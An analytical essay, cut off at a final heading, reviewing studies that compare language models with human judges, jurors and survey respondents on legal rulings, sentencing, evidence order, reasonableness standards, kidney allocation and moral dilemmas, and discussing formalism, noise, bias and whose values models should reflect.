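Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal based on a real case from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes because he supported an army that attacked civilians. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his support towards those crimes. About half the judges received a precedent that required no such proof, which favoured upholding the conviction. The others received one that required it, which favoured reversal. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the defendant's character. In one version he regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, while in the other he ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

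Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave this appeal to GPT-4o, 25 times in each of the four versions. Spamann and Klöhn had also tested 91 law students, so the three groups can be compared. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. (The figures for judges and students follow from the differences that Posner and Saran report, so they may be off by a point.)

| Defendant | Precedent favours | GPT-4o | Judges | Law students |
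|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The judges were harder on the unsympathetic defendant, and precedent had no reliable effect on them. GPT-4o and the students responded to precedent but hardly to sympathy. Legal scholars call this approach formalism, in which the judge applies the legal rules and disregards everything else. In the working-paper version, Posner and Saran (2025) described GPT-4o as "a formalist judge, not a human judge". Legal realists argue that judges also respond to fairness, policy and sympathy, and many realists think they should.

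The evidence for this contrast is thinner than it sounds. With 31 judges spread over four versions, each percentage for the judges rests on about eight people. The largest gap between GPT-4o and the judges is in the first row, and the two groups are fairly close in the other three. GPT-4o was also a formalist only in a relative sense, since it upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time even when precedent favoured reversal. Posner and Saran suspect that it leans towards upholding because appeal courts usually do. (The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so a formalist could lawfully depart from it.)

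Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned the defendant's remorse but dismissed it. When they asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold in every version. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it upheld the conviction every time in the version where the judges had mostly reversed, and it gave policy reasons. Sympathy made a difference only when they asked GPT-4o to say, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right. It endorsed the conviction of the sympathetic defendant more often, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

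Posner and Saran ran 14 further tests with other models and settings, and in 12 of them the rulings were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect of sympathy, while Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the subtle cues about character because it received only summaries of the longest documents. That seems doubtful, because the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

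### A car accident and two states' laws

Daniel Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary case. Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies. In some versions the accident happens in Kansas and both friends live in Nebraska, and in the others the states are swapped.

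The answer depends on where Parker sues. Wyoming has a rule, which specifies in advance what decides the case. Judges there apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, which leaves more to the judge. The judge works out which state has the "most significant relationship" to the case and applies that state's law. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

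In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 eight versions of the case 25 times each, for a total of 200 runs. GPT-5 reached the answer the designers considered correct in every run, while the judges reached it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no reliable effect on GPT-5 or the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 each scored 50%. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the friends' home state in every run, which was right in South Dakota and wrong in Wyoming.

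The judges' 52% accuracy depends heavily on what counts as a mistake. They followed Wyoming's rule in 10 of 13 cases and South Dakota's standard, as Klerman and Spamann read it, in 22 of 48. But Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. The standard lists the place of injury among the facts to consider, and the materials allow departures from the law of the shared home state. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all happened there. If every ruling under South Dakota's standard was permissible, the judges were right in 58 of 61 cases, or 95%.

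Some of the judges' departures from the expected answer were clear legal errors. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota rulings that departed from it, the judges treated the friends as living in different states because the driver had moved after the accident. The relevant fact is where they lived when the accident happened. If these 14 rulings and the three departures from Wyoming's rule are the only mistakes, the judges were right 72% of the time. GPT-5 still did better, but by much less than in the headline figures. The judges also had only 50 minutes, with no clerks or colleagues to consult.

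Some of the judges may have departed from the law on purpose. As a group, the judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the designers read the law as requiring it in 46%. Two of the three who broke Wyoming's rule did so to avoid the cap, citing an exception for public policy. Posner and Saran suggest the judges thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages. They acknowledge the sample is too small to establish this, but other judges have shared the objection. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, shortly after the experiment.

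GPT-5's perfect score also reflects how much the materials helped. They included both sides' arguments and the relevant authorities, and only two answers were possible. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a harder test, the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models tested were right about the facts 72% of the time on average, but their legal reasoning was right less than 40% of the time. A model that can choose correctly between two well-argued positions may still be unable to write a sound judgement from scratch.

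### Whether ignoring sympathy is a strength

Posner and Saran disagree with the many readers of the war-crimes experiment who concluded that GPT-4o was a better judge than the humans. Their main reason is that GPT-4o ruled like the law students. If following precedent and ignoring sympathy made GPT-4o the better judge, they argue, law students would also be better judges than professionals. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

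The comparison with students can't show whether the judges' response to sympathy is part of their expertise or a bad habit they picked up, because professionals can be better judges overall and still be worse at one part of the job. Experienced drivers, for example, are safer than learners but may well check their mirrors less often.

Posner and Saran's better argument is that rules sometimes produce results nobody intended. Lawmakers can't foresee every case, so someone has to notice when a rule leads to an absurd or cruel outcome. Judges who can depart from the rule may prevent that outcome and help keep public confidence in the law. Formalists reply that this gives judges power that belongs to lawmakers. Posner and Saran illustrate the dispute with New York's bail law, which required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. Many judges also considered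 public safety. A realist might say they made the law workable, though a formalist would say they undermined it.

The realist defence suits the judges' departures from the law better in the cap experiment than in the war crimes one. An objection to the cap applies to every badly injured plaintiff, likeable or not, and a judge can state it openly, as two did. Posner and Saran distinguish this moral view from sympathy for a particular person. The commander's later remorse has little bearing on whether he directed his support towards war crimes, although they allow that it might be relevant to his state of mind at the time. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. If a judge relies on something without saying so, the losing side can't challenge it on appeal.

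So ignoring sympathy in the war-crimes case looks like accuracy. Applying the cap without hesitation may be a failure of judgement, but only if judges are entitled to soften the law. GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout tended to avoid the cap, as the judges did, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro always gave the expected answer.

Posner and Saran can imagine language models deciding low-stakes disputes by mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the results, but they don't expect this to cover many cases. In a draft summary of their work, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Claude suggested using AI where strict rule-following is desirable. Posner and Saran edited the summary to add that they doubted there were many such cases.

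### Sentences close to the judges' average

Judges can usually choose from a wide range of sentences, so researchers can't write a case with one correct sentence. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the same two fictional offenders, one for rape and one for violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. They were also closer to the judges' mean sentence than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argue that models which come closer to this mean than the judges do are "closer to any plausible ground truth". They conclude that properly prompted models may sentence more accurately than judges.

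A small example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose five judges give the same offender 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, so their mean is 8. A clerk who knows no law gives 8 years every time, and a language model gives 9. The table shows the mean squared error of the judges, the clerk and the model for three possible right answers.

| Right sentence | Five judges | Clerk (always 8) | Model (always 9) |
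|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 years | 24 | 16 | 9 |
| 4 years | 24 | 16 | 25 |

The clerk's mean squared error is 8 lower than the judges' in every row, because the clerk has the same bias as the judges but no noise, and the judges' noise squared is 8. This difference doesn't measure how well the clerk understands the case. If the right sentence is 4 years, the clerk gives 8 years every time, while one of the judges gives 4.

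The last row also shows that being near the mean doesn't guarantee a smaller error. When the right sentence is 4 years, the model's error is slightly larger than a typical judge's, even though the model is much closer to the judges' mean. The experiment is good evidence that the models were less noisy, which is an advantage, but it can't show whether their sentences were too harsh or too lenient.

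*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study of real cases, found that language models' sentences correlated strongly with those the courts had imposed and were about as severe. This shows that models can reproduce sentencing practice, which could help lawyers predict a sentence or spot an unusual one. But if courts punish some offence too harshly, a model that matches them will do the same.

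### The order of the evidence

Formalists and realists disagree about when a judge may depart from a rule, but neither would defend a verdict that changes because the same evidence arrives in a different order. If A and B are two pieces of evidence, probability theory gives

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B).

Both sides are the probability of A and B together, so the order in which someone learns them shouldn't affect the conclusion.

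*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each case had one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence, and the researchers varied which came last. Half of the conditions also included an interim rating after the first passage. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each rated the defendant's guilt 720 times on a scale from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). The paper compared these ratings with 715 from an earlier experiment on Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people. The table gives the average final ratings.

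| Last passage | Interim rating? | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests innocence | No | 4.54 | 3.54 | 4.79 |
| Suggests guilt | No | 5.38 | 4.77 | 5.02 |
| Suggests innocence | Yes | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.75 |
| Suggests guilt | Yes | 5.77 | 6.04 | 5.35 |

People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave higher ratings when the evidence of guilt came last. Without an interim rating, the difference was 0.84 points for people, 1.23 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for GPT-5.2. The order of evidence therefore affected the newer model much less than it affected the older model or people.

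The interim rating made people give more weight to whatever they read last. It raised GPT-4o's final ratings regardless of which passage came last, but raised GPT-5.2's mainly when the evidence of guilt came last. This could matter if a court or a prosecutor's office asked a model to assess a case at several stages.

Bessis and colleagues instructed the models to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify the rating, but none of these instructions removed the effect of order. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the effect by about 0.3 points, while telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased it by about 0.4 points. The cases were much shorter than real case files, so the size of the effect in a real trial could be quite different.

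### Mock jurors

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated, with language models, an experiment in which people had read an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial and decided whether the defendant was guilty. The transcript's 24 versions differed in the defendant's race and social status, the number of accusers (one or five) and the delay before the report (5, 20 or 35 years). GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 768 responses each.

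On average, the models estimated the probability of guilt at about 64%, compared with 59% for people, but they convicted in only 21% of cases, compared with 49%. The models' threshold for conviction therefore seems to have been higher. Someone who convicts whenever guilt is more than 60% likely treats a wrongful conviction as only one and a half times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, so in this respect the models' verdicts fit the law better than people's.

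The models' estimates also varied much less than people's. Their standard deviations ranged from 2.7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 11.8 for o1, while people's ranged from 22 to 32, depending on the version. But factors other than the strength of the evidence also affected the models' judgements. Like people, the models were somewhat harsher on white defendants. They were also more likely to convict when the accuser reported the assault after 5 years than after 35, whereas the delay had little effect on people.

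The number of accusers had by far the largest effect. With five accusers instead of one, the odds of a guilty verdict were about 18 times as high. Sun and colleagues count this as a bias, but that is debatable, because similar accusations from several people can be real evidence of guilt, especially if the accusations are independent. Many legal systems restrict such evidence because jurors may give it too much weight, and the experiment doesn't show how much weight would have been right.

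### What counts as reasonable

Many laws depend on whether someone acted reasonably, and courts decide what that means. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested 26 language models on 25 questions of this kind, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They asked each model every question 20 times. They also surveyed 500 people and asked roughly half for a reasonable amount and the rest for an ideal one.

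The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers but varied less. On 20 of the 25 questions, the spread of answers differed significantly between models and people, usually because the models agreed more with one another. For example, nearly all the models said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice. Patel and colleagues suggest that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule. In the car accident case, GPT-5 similarly treated South Dakota's standard as having only one answer.

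Some of the differences would matter a great deal to the people affected. The median answer for how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal was 10 days among people and 90 days among models. The medians for the wait before a criminal trial were 6 weeks among people and 12 weeks among models. People's answer for how long an employer may stop a former employee from joining a competitor was 6 months, and the models' answer was 12 months. People's answer for the share of profits a car manufacturer should spend on extra safety features was 15%, and the models' answer was 5%.

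Patel and colleagues conclude that the models lean towards the government and perhaps towards corporations. The pattern isn't uniform, because the models also set a lower price than people did for a demonstration permit and a lower limit on data breaches by technology companies. Some of the models' answers may come from existing law rather than from a bias towards the authorities. US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order. If the models were repeating that figure, their answers reflected what the law allows, while people's answers may have reflected what they thought was fair.

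## Moral trade-offs that have no answer key

Suppose two patients are eligible for the only available kidney, and one is younger while the other drinks less. There is no statute or precedent to check the choice against, as there is for a legal ruling, and no later event will show which fact should have counted for more. Researchers can still study how people and language models weigh such facts, whether they express uncertainty, and how a model responds when someone tells it which values to apply.

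### Two patients and one kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine language models choices that people had faced in three earlier studies. The models, released in 2024 and 2025, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and two DeepSeek models. In the main experiments, the researchers told the models that a kidney transplant almost always succeeds and that a patient who doesn't get one will probably die within a year.

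In the first experiment, each patient had an age (18, 32, 55 or 90), a number of alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis (0, 1 or 2) and a number of dependents (0, 1 or 2). In nine of the 14 pairs, the patients differed in only one respect. Most people preferred the younger patient and the lighter drinker, and the models generally did too. Most people also favoured the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. GPT-4o favoured the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but its choices did not match people's when age or drinking differed as well.

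The second experiment tested choices that these pairs don't cover, such as when the younger patient is also the heavier drinker. The researchers created eight patients, one for each combination of three facts: age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day), and health (no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission). 289 people judged all 28 possible pairs, and each model went through them 30 times. The researchers then ranked the patients by how often they were chosen.

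People and models agreed on the top two and bottom two patients but not on the order in between. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, while many models did the reverse. Some models decided every case on a single fact. Both DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

Take a 30-year-old who has five drinks a day and skin cancer in remission, and a 70-year-old who has one drink a month and is otherwise healthy. Suppose a decision maker balances the facts by giving 4 points for being young, 3 for rarely drinking and 2 for having no other major illness. The 30-year-old scores 4 and the 70-year-old scores 3 + 2 = 5, so the 70-year-old gets the kidney. If the 30-year-old had never had cancer, the score would be 6 to 5 the other way. (The points are invented, but they put all eight patients in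 the same order as people's choices did.)

| The 30-year-old heavy drinker | Balancing | Age always decides | Drinking always decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has cancer in remission | 70-year-old | 30-year-old | 70-year-old |
| Is otherwise healthy | 30-year-old | 30-year-old | 70-year-old |

In the first row, a decision maker who looks only at drinking agrees with one who balances the factors, but the second row shows that this is a coincidence.

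In *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State University article (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini says that chatbots "fixate on a single factor, like drinking habits" instead of balancing several as people do. This contrast may be overstated, because a crowd can seem to balance facts even when nobody in it does. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 40 look only at age, 35 look only at drinking, and 25 look at health first and use age to break ties. Against a healthy, older patient who drinks less, a 30-year-old heavy drinker gets 65 votes if healthy, but only 40 after having had cancer. The majority switches as a points system would, though every voter follows a simple rule. So the experiment shows that the models' rankings differed from the crowd's, but not how flexibly each person was thinking.

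The models' priorities also depended on how the researchers ran the test. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when they had access to their earlier answers, but always chose the younger patient when they were given each pair on its own. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, when given each pair on its own, chose whichever patient was described first if the choice was between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in equal health. A hospital that asked one of these models about priorities could therefore get a different answer after a change in the software around the model.

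The third experiment included pairs of patients in which one was better off in every respect, and other pairs known to divide people. Over 90% of people typically agreed on the easy pairs, and the models agreed with them. On several of the divisive pairs, most models chose the patient most people had rejected. The models gave more weight to the years of life gained and the hours a patient could work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to time on the waiting list and obesity. The pattern is similar outside medicine. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum, and found that the models reproduced people's judgements only where people largely agreed, which is where an adviser is least needed.

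### Leaving it to a coin

In the first kidney experiment, 17% of people's choices went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Dickerson and colleagues argue that such uniform answers hide reasonable disagreement. But the 17% reflects disagreement between people, while repeated runs of one model are more like asking one person the same question many times. Giving the same answer each time is not in itself a sign of overconfidence.

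The researchers reply that a hospital would consult a single model repeatedly, so its answers should reflect the range of views in the population. This is a fair point, because if every hospital used the same model, a patient it ranked second would be passed over at all of them, whereas doctors who disagree with one another would sometimes choose that patient.

Offering a coin flip is a better test of indecision, because each person can choose it. When Dickerson and colleagues added this option to the 14 pairs, people used it fairly evenly across them, but most models hardly ever used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still much less than people did. The models still rarely declined to choose when the researchers replaced the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". GPT-4o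 and DeepSeek-V3 flipped the coin almost every time when the researchers turned up the setting that controls randomness, but much of their output at that setting was gibberish.

More coin flips wouldn't necessarily be better. Someone may flip a coin because the two patients have equal claims and a lottery treats them equally, or, as Hosseini suggests, to avoid responsibility for the result. A judge or a transplant committee usually has to decide. The more serious problem is that a doctor who gets a firm answer from one of these models isn't warned that people are split on the case.

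### Training a model on people's choices

One possible remedy is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four fairly small open models on the choices of 132 people who had each judged 40 kidney pairs. They trained the models on each person's first 30 choices, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the last ten.

Training raised the share of choices the models predicted from 54–58%, only slightly better than guessing, to 69–77%. Nobody could predict every choice, since people disagree and sometimes change their own answers over time. When a coin flip was also an option, training raised accuracy from 41–46% to 56–66%. These are large gains from a small amount of data, but a decision tree trained on the same choices did about as well as the best language model, scoring 78% without the coin flip option and 64% with it.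 As with predicting reoffending, a simple predictive model seems to be enough when the facts fit in a table.

Training also taught the models that people are sometimes undecided, but not which cases make them undecided. None of the models flipped the coin before training. Afterwards they often did, but over 60% of their flips came on pairs where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip on over 75% of the pairs where the person had flipped.

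Showing a language model some of a person's past choices, without training it, didn't reliably improve its predictions. The researchers gave eight of the original nine models 20 of a person's choices and asked them to predict that person's other 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 58% to 64%, but GPT-4o fell from 61% to 57%, and most of the others changed little. A decision tree fitted to the same 20 choices reached 77%, and a small neural network reached 82%, so the examples contained useful information that the language models didn't use well.

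### The same verdict for different reasons

Fine-tuning of this kind rewards a model for choosing the same patient as people, whatever the reason. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, tested how much models' reasons can differ from people's when their verdicts match. They gave 500 short moral questions from ETHICS, an existing test, to seven models and to three people per question. For three of the five types of question, they also compared the reasons that people and models picked from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88 to 89% of questions. The people agreed with one another at about the same rate, so these models' verdicts matched people's about as well as anyone could expect.

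People and models differed more in their reasons. In one question, somebody asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he says no, because he stole the car. All three people and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the people classed it as irrelevant, while every model classed it as morally wrong. Across all the questions about excuses, people's most common classification was "irrelevant", at 38%, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. These models also referred much less often to keeping promises, the principle people cited most.

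This kind of difference matters when the case changes. Suppose the driver says he needn't pay because his car is red. Someone who rejected the first excuse because theft has nothing to do with tolls will reject this one too, but someone who rejected it only because theft is wrong has no reason to, since having a red car isn't wrong.

But the people's reasons also differed a lot from one another. Machidon and colleagues measured how much two sets of chosen principles overlapped, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). On the questions about excuses, two people overlapped by 0.27 on average, and a person and a model by 0.24. On questions about everyday wrongdoing, the figures were 0.42 and 0.35. So a model's reasons were only slightly further from a person's than another person's were. The stronger evidence of a real difference is that the leading models' reasons were much closer to one another's,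 at 0.48 and 0.69, and differed from people's in the same direction. The human answers came from only five people with a broadly Central European background, so a different group might have given different results. The models and people may also have reached their verdicts for reasons other than the ones they chose.

### High correlations and small changes of wording

When people and models rate actions on a scale, researchers often report the correlation between the two sets of ratings. Correlation measures whether the ratings rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Suppose people rate four actions 3, 4, 6 and 7 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good), and a model rates them 1, 3, 7 and 9. The model's rating is always twice the people's rating minus 5, so the correlation is a perfect 1, yet the ratings never match. An employer who dismissed everyone whose action scored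 below 4 would dismiss one employee using the people's ratings and two using the model's.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a similar result from a study led by Matthew Grizzard. The researchers compared predictions from GPT-4o and the older text-davinci-003 with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The correlation was high, but ChatGPT's ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. It tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse. The models also gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently. One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values, though this comparison is a little unfair because an average over hundreds of people can fall almost anywhere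 on a scale, while a single answer is usually a round number.

A high correlation may also hold only for familiar cases. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues changed a few words, or even one letter, in each of 30 scenarios from earlier psychology experiments. These edits changed the meaning, so a good judge should change the rating too. They collected ratings from 374 people and four models on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

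| Scenario | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |

The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. The changes moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o mini's by only 0.42. Even the ratings from Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, moved by only 1.25 points.

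Some of the altered scenarios were absurd, such as one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and people disagreed more about them, so part of the drop may reflect confusion about what was being asked. Such confusion can't explain the result for the prisoner example, because the altered sentence makes sense and a parole official could easily meet both versions. The models tested are old, and newer ones may well respond to the changed word. Still, a near-perfect match on well-known scenarios is weak evidence that a model will match people on a new one.

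### Telling a model which theory to apply

If a model's own priorities are unsuitable, an official could try telling it which ones to use. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) tested this in *Human Realignment*, giving GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini 41 dilemmas. Many were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Without special instructions, the models sacrificed the smaller number in 64% of their answers, compared with 52% for people.

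Engel and colleagues then wrote three instructions. The utilitarian one told the model to save as many lives as possible. The deontological one, which reflects German constitutional law, told it to treat human dignity as absolute and never weigh lives against one another. The third told it to respect dignity but allowed it to balance dignity against the number of lives saved.

The three models responded quite differently to the instructions. GPT-3.5 was the most responsive, but it often refused to decide when the two theories clearly conflicted. GPT-4 was "outright utilitarian" and essentially ignored the instruction to treat dignity as absolute. o3-mini followed that instruction closely but did not balance dignity against lives when told to. The dignity instruction reduced the average sacrifice rate across the three models to 29%. That average is misleading because two-thirds of the answers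 came from GPT-3.5, and the researchers' main measure counts a refusal to decide as a decision not to sacrifice anyone. A court using GPT-4 would have benefited little from the instruction.

The balancing instruction allowed trade-offs but didn't specify how many lives would justify a sacrifice, so it's harder to say what following it would have looked like. A magistrate would face a similar problem if told to weigh needless detentions against harmful releases without being told how bad each one is. o3-mini may have failed to balance partly because the instruction left the hardest part of the decision open.

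GPT-4's utilitarian leaning may not extend to other models. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 scenarios to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet and found that their answers depended on context. This contradicts the common assumption that such models are simply utilitarian. An official who wants a model to apply a particular moral theory would therefore have to test whether that model does so.

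### Whose values count

All these comparisons use some group of people as the standard, and the choice of group is a moral decision. Fetzer notes that the people in the kidney studies had no specified medical training. Engel and colleagues took some of their human answers from a website of trolley problems. Using lay people is defensible because they donate the kidneys and may one day need them. Transplant doctors know more about how long each patient would live with the kidney, which helps with the predictive part of the decision, but medical training doesn't settle how much a patient's drinking should count against them.

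Countries' laws also differ on these trade-offs. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the government shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground, ruling that the state may not weigh lives against one another. Some common-law courts have accepted that necessity can justify killing one person to save others, although an English court rejected this in 1884 in the case of two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens. A model that gives the same answer in every country will therefore conflict with the law in some of them.

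Asking a model to answer as someone from another country may not solve this. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of non-Western cultures. People make similar mistakes. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that liberals and conservatives misjudge each other's moral values in predictable ways.

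Some researchers think that agreement with people is the wrong target. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the tests mainly measure whether models match human judgements on carefully prepared scenarios. But people can be wrong, and a model that matched the participants in the kidney study perfectly would also reproduce any unfair prejudice they had against drinkers. Prepared scenarios also don't test whether a model can pick out the relevant facts. The kidney pairs listed only a few facts that the researchers had already selected, while a doctor has to notice what matters in a long file.

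*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives a partial defence of learning from crowds, using Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose three people judge a case independently and each is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Condorcet's jury theorem shows that a majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters when each is more likely to be right than wrong, and less accurate when each is more likely to be wrong. If three people are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, but if they are each right 40% of the time, it is right only 35% of the time. Crowds should therefore be a good guide on easy moral questions, where most people judge well, but not on trolley problems. The divisive kidney pairs seem more like trolley problems. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer and that people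 make their mistakes independently, which they don't if they share a prejudice.

Even on easy questions, a model can learn the crowd's answers without learning what those answers depend on. Delphi, an earlier model trained on crowdsourced judgements, called genocide wrong but said it was "okay" if it created jobs. According to the article, this was due to how Delphi handled the wording, not to the use of crowds.

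Engel and colleagues give a different reason to care about agreement, which applies whether or not the majority is right. They accept that the law sometimes departs from popular opinion for good reasons, but argue that democratically legitimate bodies, not the companies that design language models, should decide when it does. On this view, a gap between a model and the public raises the question of who chose the model's priorities, even if the model is right. If a transplant authority published a points system like the one above, patients could see the 3 points for rarely drinking and argue that they should be 1, or 0. Dickerson and colleagues had to put 28 pairs to Llama 3.3 70B, 30 times each, to discover that it always favoured the lighter drinker, and there is no sign that anyone chose that priority.

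## Whether the same case gets the same verdict

We can check whether a decision maker would pick the same patient for a kidney a week later, even if nobody can say for certain which patient should get it. Researchers have looked for inconsistency in the decisions of survey participants, judges and language models, and found more in all three than a patient or a defendant would want.

### People who judge a case twice

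Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas about whether to cause one person's death to save five others. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). Six to eight days later they answered again, with only the names changed. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. On average, 14% of the ratings crossed the middle of the scale, from favouring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse. These ratings moved by an average of 3.6 points out of a possible six. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one verdict.

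People might change a verdict because they have thought of a good reason between rounds, rather than through noise. To check, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round. Good reasons should produce lasting changes, but people who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds were more likely than others to reverse one again. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Most of the changes therefore look like noise, although some of that noise may come from careless clicking rather than unstable moral views.

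Two papers on kidney choices report studies that questioned the same people more often. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran one study with 30 people and another with 82, over up to ten sessions in two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, with the order of the patients and facts shuffled. In the larger study, people repeated their own choice about 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney. On pairs that divided people, participants in the two studies departed from their usual choice 10–18% of the time. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,410 people, of whom 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. These 404 departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, again more often on the harder pairs.

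These percentages understate how often two answers conflict, because they count departures from each person's most common answer. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time gives matching answers on two occasions with probability

0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76,

so about a quarter of such pairs of answers conflict.

Keswani and colleagues found that some participants simplified their method over the sessions and used fewer facts by the end, while the changes in others looked random. Simple AI models trained on people's choices made more mistakes in predicting participants whose choices were least stable. When a person has given two different answers to the same case, it is unclear which one a model should learn.

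### Judges in the same courthouse

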